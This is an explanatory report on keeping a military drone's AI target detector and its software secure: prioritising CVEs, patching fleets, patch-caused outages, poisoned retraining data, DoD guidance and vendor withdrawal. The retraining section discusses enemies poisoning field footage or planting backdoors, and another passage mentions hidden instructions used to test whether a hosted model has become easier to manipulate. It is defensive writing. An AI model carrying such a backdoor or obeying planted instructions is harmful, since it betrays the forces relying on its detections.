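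The delay before exploitation matters more for a drone that rarely gets new software. For 23% of the 495 flaws, there was evidence of attacks on or before the day the CVE appeared, so even an immediate patch might have come too late. The median delay was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. If a drone gets new software once a year, a fix takes six months on average to reach it, more than twice the median delay. But a third of the exploited flaws were in software for managing websites, so the figures are a better guide to internet-facing servers than to drones.

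Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including two in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows. Attackers used those two to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, and then tried to reach other machines.

Many flaws found by AI have not yet been patched. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used the company's Mythos model to search important software for flaws since April 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this with Anthropic's dashboard, which showed 629 fixes and only 5,087 findings reported to maintainers. By the dashboard's figures, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, compared with about one in 175 of all findings in the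 ledger.

No one had yet checked most of the other findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that people had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. Passing on unchecked findings leaves maintainers to check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six, all of low severity. Meanwhile, a model may already have found a serious flaw in the drone's video library that the air force cannot look up because it has no CVE number.

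### From a parts list to a repair list

The drone programme has to study only those of the 100,000 entries that match its own components. Suppose, with invented figures, that its bills of materials list 400 components across the drone, the ground station and the training servers. Software compares their names and versions with the year's CVEs and finds 300 matches. Engineers find that the faulty code is missing or switched off in 240 of these, and that an attacker could send data or commands to it in only 12 of the other 60. At half an hour per match, the review takes one person about four weeks.

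The table puts five real flaws, all described earlier, into an imaginary programme.

| Part | Flaw | Can an attacker reach it? | Order of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray 2.50 on developers' computers | CVE-2025-62593 | Yes, through a malicious web page, and attackers already do this | First, within three days |
| Triton 25.05 on the ground server | CVE-2025-23319 | Yes, from any machine on the ground network | Second; restrict connections today |
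| NVIDIA Container Toolkit 1.17.6 on the training servers | CVE-2025-23266 | Only if somebody runs a malicious container there | Third |
| MAVLink 1.0 on the drone | CVE-2020-10282 | Only after getting past the radio link's encryption | At the next planned upgrade |
| vLLM 0.8.3 in the headquarters assistant | CVE-2025-32444 | No, because the Mooncake component is not installed | Update in the normal cycle |

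*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, exposure and likely harm as well as severity score. By score alone, the toolkit flaw (9.0) would come before the Triton flaw (8.1), although the toolkit flaw is harder to reach in this programme. The three-day limit for Ray follows a CISA directive. According to Garrity, the directive recommends patching within three days when a flaw poses the greatest risk, for example because attackers are exploiting it.

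Lists of exploited flaws may omit some that matter to military users, because a state may save an attack for a war. A flaw that would let an enemy replace the detector on every drone deserves early repair even if nobody has recorded an attack. The lists also omit some flaws that attackers already use. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA's catalogue contained only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it benefits from reporting such gaps, but checking a second list takes little effort.

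The order in which flaws should be fixed can also change. An engineer might install Mooncake next month, or an intruder might use the Ray flaw to take over a developer's computer and attack Triton from there. The programme therefore has to repeat the review whenever its software or connections change.

### Patching a drone

Unlike an office computer, a drone may have no connection that can deliver a patch, in which case a technician has to bring it on a laptop or disk. If technicians can update four drones a day between flights, a fleet of 40 flies with mixed software versions for ten days. The air force needs a record of each drone's version, or a drone that was away during the update may stay vulnerable for months.

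Testers also have to retest the detector after a patch to the computer it runs on, as DoD's guide requires when administrators fix serious flaws. A new graphics library may resize frames or round numbers slightly differently. If the detector draws a box around anything that scores above 0.5, a launcher that scored 0.502 before the patch might score 0.499 afterwards and lose its box. Testers can run the same footage through the old and new software and inspect only the frames where the boxes differ.

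If the detector shares a computer with the flight controls, the patch may also need new flight-safety tests and certification. A separate computer avoids much of this but adds weight and uses power.

Until a patch has been tested, the air force can make the flaw harder to reach. In the example, it could block all connections to Triton except those from the two computers that send it video. That would shut out a stolen maintenance laptop within minutes without changing the software that runs the model.

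### Patches that cause outages

On 17 November 2026 an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications went offline. The NSA said this happened during scheduled routine maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports a more specific explanation from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said that after an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patching had caused some systems to "not come back up".

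A source confirmed this cause to Matishak (2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). The NSA closed its headquarters to most employees that evening. The network was working the next day, but staff had to arrive in stages because logging in put a heavy load on it. The source said classified national security work continued. By 20 November the outage appeared to be over (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

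AI had helped to find flaws in PHP, but Matishak could not establish whether it had found the one that the NSA was patching. The government said there was no sign of an attack. The outage supports the warning from former security officials, in DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026), that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. It does not show that patching does more harm than good, because nobody has published how many other systems installed the PHP patches without trouble.

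Forces can reduce that risk by patching a few machines first. A small trial is most likely to catch the faults that would disable the most machines. Suppose an air force has 40 ground stations and tries a patch on two. If the patch stops every station from restarting, the trial reveals the fault and the other 38 keep working. If it stops only one station in 20, the trial has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, but patching all 40 would disable only about two.

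Some faults take longer to appear. Microsoft traced its 11 November outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. A two-day trial would probably have missed the defect, so crews also need a tested way to undo a patch.

DoD's guide notes that containers let a team return to an earlier version of a model. They also let the team reverse a change to the detector without removing a security patch from the operating system beneath it. Removing the patch would reopen the flaw, so the team would then have to restore the restrictions on connections.

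### Retraining on field data

Under DoD's guide, owners should define, before a model enters service, the conditions for retraining it. For the drone, these could cover how far accuracy must fall before retraining, who may start it, which footage developers may use, which tests the new detector must pass and who signs it. If the system retrained automatically whenever accuracy fell, the enemy could choose when it retrained by putting out decoys until the detector failed.

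Developers can check where each image came from, using signed records of the drone and flight, and have people relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. They can also limit how much any one place contributes. Suppose 8,000 of 20,000 new images show a valley where the enemy has set out decoys. A limit of 1,000 images per area would cut the valley's share from 40% to about 8%. The limit should be a fixed number, not a percentage, because in the language-model experiments the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. Even 1,000 may be too many, since nobody has established how many poisoned images a detector needs.

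Testers should use withheld footage to compare each new detector with a fixed, older version as well as the previous one, so that they can detect a gradual decline. If the rules let each version find one percentage point fewer launchers than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate by ten points even though every update passed.

That older detector can also serve as the *known-good model*, the version crews return to if an update goes wrong. The air force should store it offline with its hash, its training data and the software it needs, and regularly check that it still runs on the patched drone. If investigators find poisoned footage, developers can retrain from this version without that footage. However, any undetected backdoor from the original training would still be in the known-good model, and it may not recognise the enemy's newest camouflage.

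### What DoD's guide asks of owners

| When | What the guide calls for | What this could mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout service | A strategy for monitoring performance and security | Watch for sudden changes in detections, floods of misleading data and unusual queries |
| When adding a model | Scans for known vulnerabilities and insecure code | Scan each retrained detector and its software |
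| After an alert from US Cyber Command | Patches for the flaws in the alert | Patch the ground station and the drone's computer |
| At least once a year | A review of the security controls | Check that old accounts and connections are gone |
| At retirement | Destruction of the model's weights, data, test results, containers and web applications | Wipe the drones, the servers and the maintenance laptops |

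Older DoD rules make monitoring mandatory, though an authorising official may accept the risk of going without it if they document the reasons. DoD largely leaves system owners and its chief AI office to decide how often to check a model and how much loss of accuracy is too much. This flexibility makes sense because a drone over a battlefield needs closer attention than a parts forecast, but an understaffed owner could set a very loose limit. The guide also warns that an attacker can send inputs meant to make monitoring itself more expensive. The drone's monitor should therefore group repeated alarms so that one attacker cannot take up all of an analyst's time.

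A yearly review is too infrequent to be the main defence in a year with 100,000 new CVEs. It is better suited to finding problems that no scanner checks for, such as a contractor's account that still works after the contract has ended.

Disposal matters because a retired detector is still useful to an enemy. Its successor probably learned from much of the same footage, so camouflage that fools the old model may fool the new one too. For cloud storage, DoD relies on destroying the encryption keys, which makes the data unreadable, but unencrypted copies on a developer's laptop or at the labelling company are unaffected. A contract can require suppliers to delete their copies and certify the deletion, but the air force has no sure way to verify it.

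### When a supplier changes or withdraws its model

Military systems often outlive their suppliers' support. In 2015, a year after Microsoft stopped issuing public fixes for Windows XP, the US Navy agreed to pay the company about $9 million to keep supporting XP and other old products. Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. CISA has issued a directive on unsupported devices at the edge of federal networks.

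AI suppliers can also leave for reasons unrelated to a system's age. In 2018, after employee protests, Google announced that it would not renew its Project Maven contract. If a force holds the model file and has the right to use it, the model keeps working after the vendor leaves, although nobody may be able to retrain it. A model that runs only on the vendor's servers stops when the vendor switches it off. If the vendor gave six months' notice and a replacement took nine months to test and approve, users would have no model for three months.

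A vendor can also change a hosted model without changing its name. Users can detect large changes by asking the model the same questions every day. If an assistant normally answers 180 of 200 test questions correctly, a fall to 160 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall to 176 could easily be. Some of the questions should include hidden instructions, because an update could make the model more accurate but easier to manipulate.

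Contracts can require the vendor to give notice of changes, keep the old version available and place the weights, training code and data in *escrow*, where a third party holds them and releases them if the vendor withdraws. Escrow creates another copy for an intruder to steal, and it helps only if the force has people who can use the material. Running an open-weight model on the force's own servers avoids sudden withdrawal, but the force then has to find and fix the model's weaknesses itself.

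### Does AI flaw-finding help attackers or defenders more?

Garrity thinks giving defenders access to advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication also stayed near 200 per half-year, while the number of publicly catalogued flaws (CVEs) rose sharply. Software makers can search their own code for flaws before release, when attackers have not yet seen it.

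Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches. An attacker can see from a patch which code has changed, work out the flaw, and attack systems that have not installed the fix. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds, whereas VulnCheck found early exploitation steady. The two organisations use different sources and definitions, and neither measures attacks on weapons.

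Publishing a flaw in a long-lived system makes that system safer only if its owner can install the fix quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone has ten years of service left and a flaw that nobody has published. If the enemy has a 2% chance each year of finding and using the flaw, the total risk over those ten years is about 18%. If a researcher publishes the flaw and a patch, the enemy has a 10% chance of using it in each half-year that the drone stays unpatched. Installing the patch within six months lowers the total risk to 10%, but installing it after two years raises the risk to 34%. In this example, publication lowers the risk only if the drone is patched within about a year.

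If AI raised the enemy's own chance of finding the flaw to 5% a year, the risk from keeping it secret would be about 40%, and publishing it would help even if the patch took more than two years. Better enemy AI therefore strengthens the case for defenders to search first, unless it speeds up attacks on published flaws even more. An air force can avoid part of this problem when only it and its vendor hold the code, because they can find a flaw and repair the whole fleet before telling anyone else.
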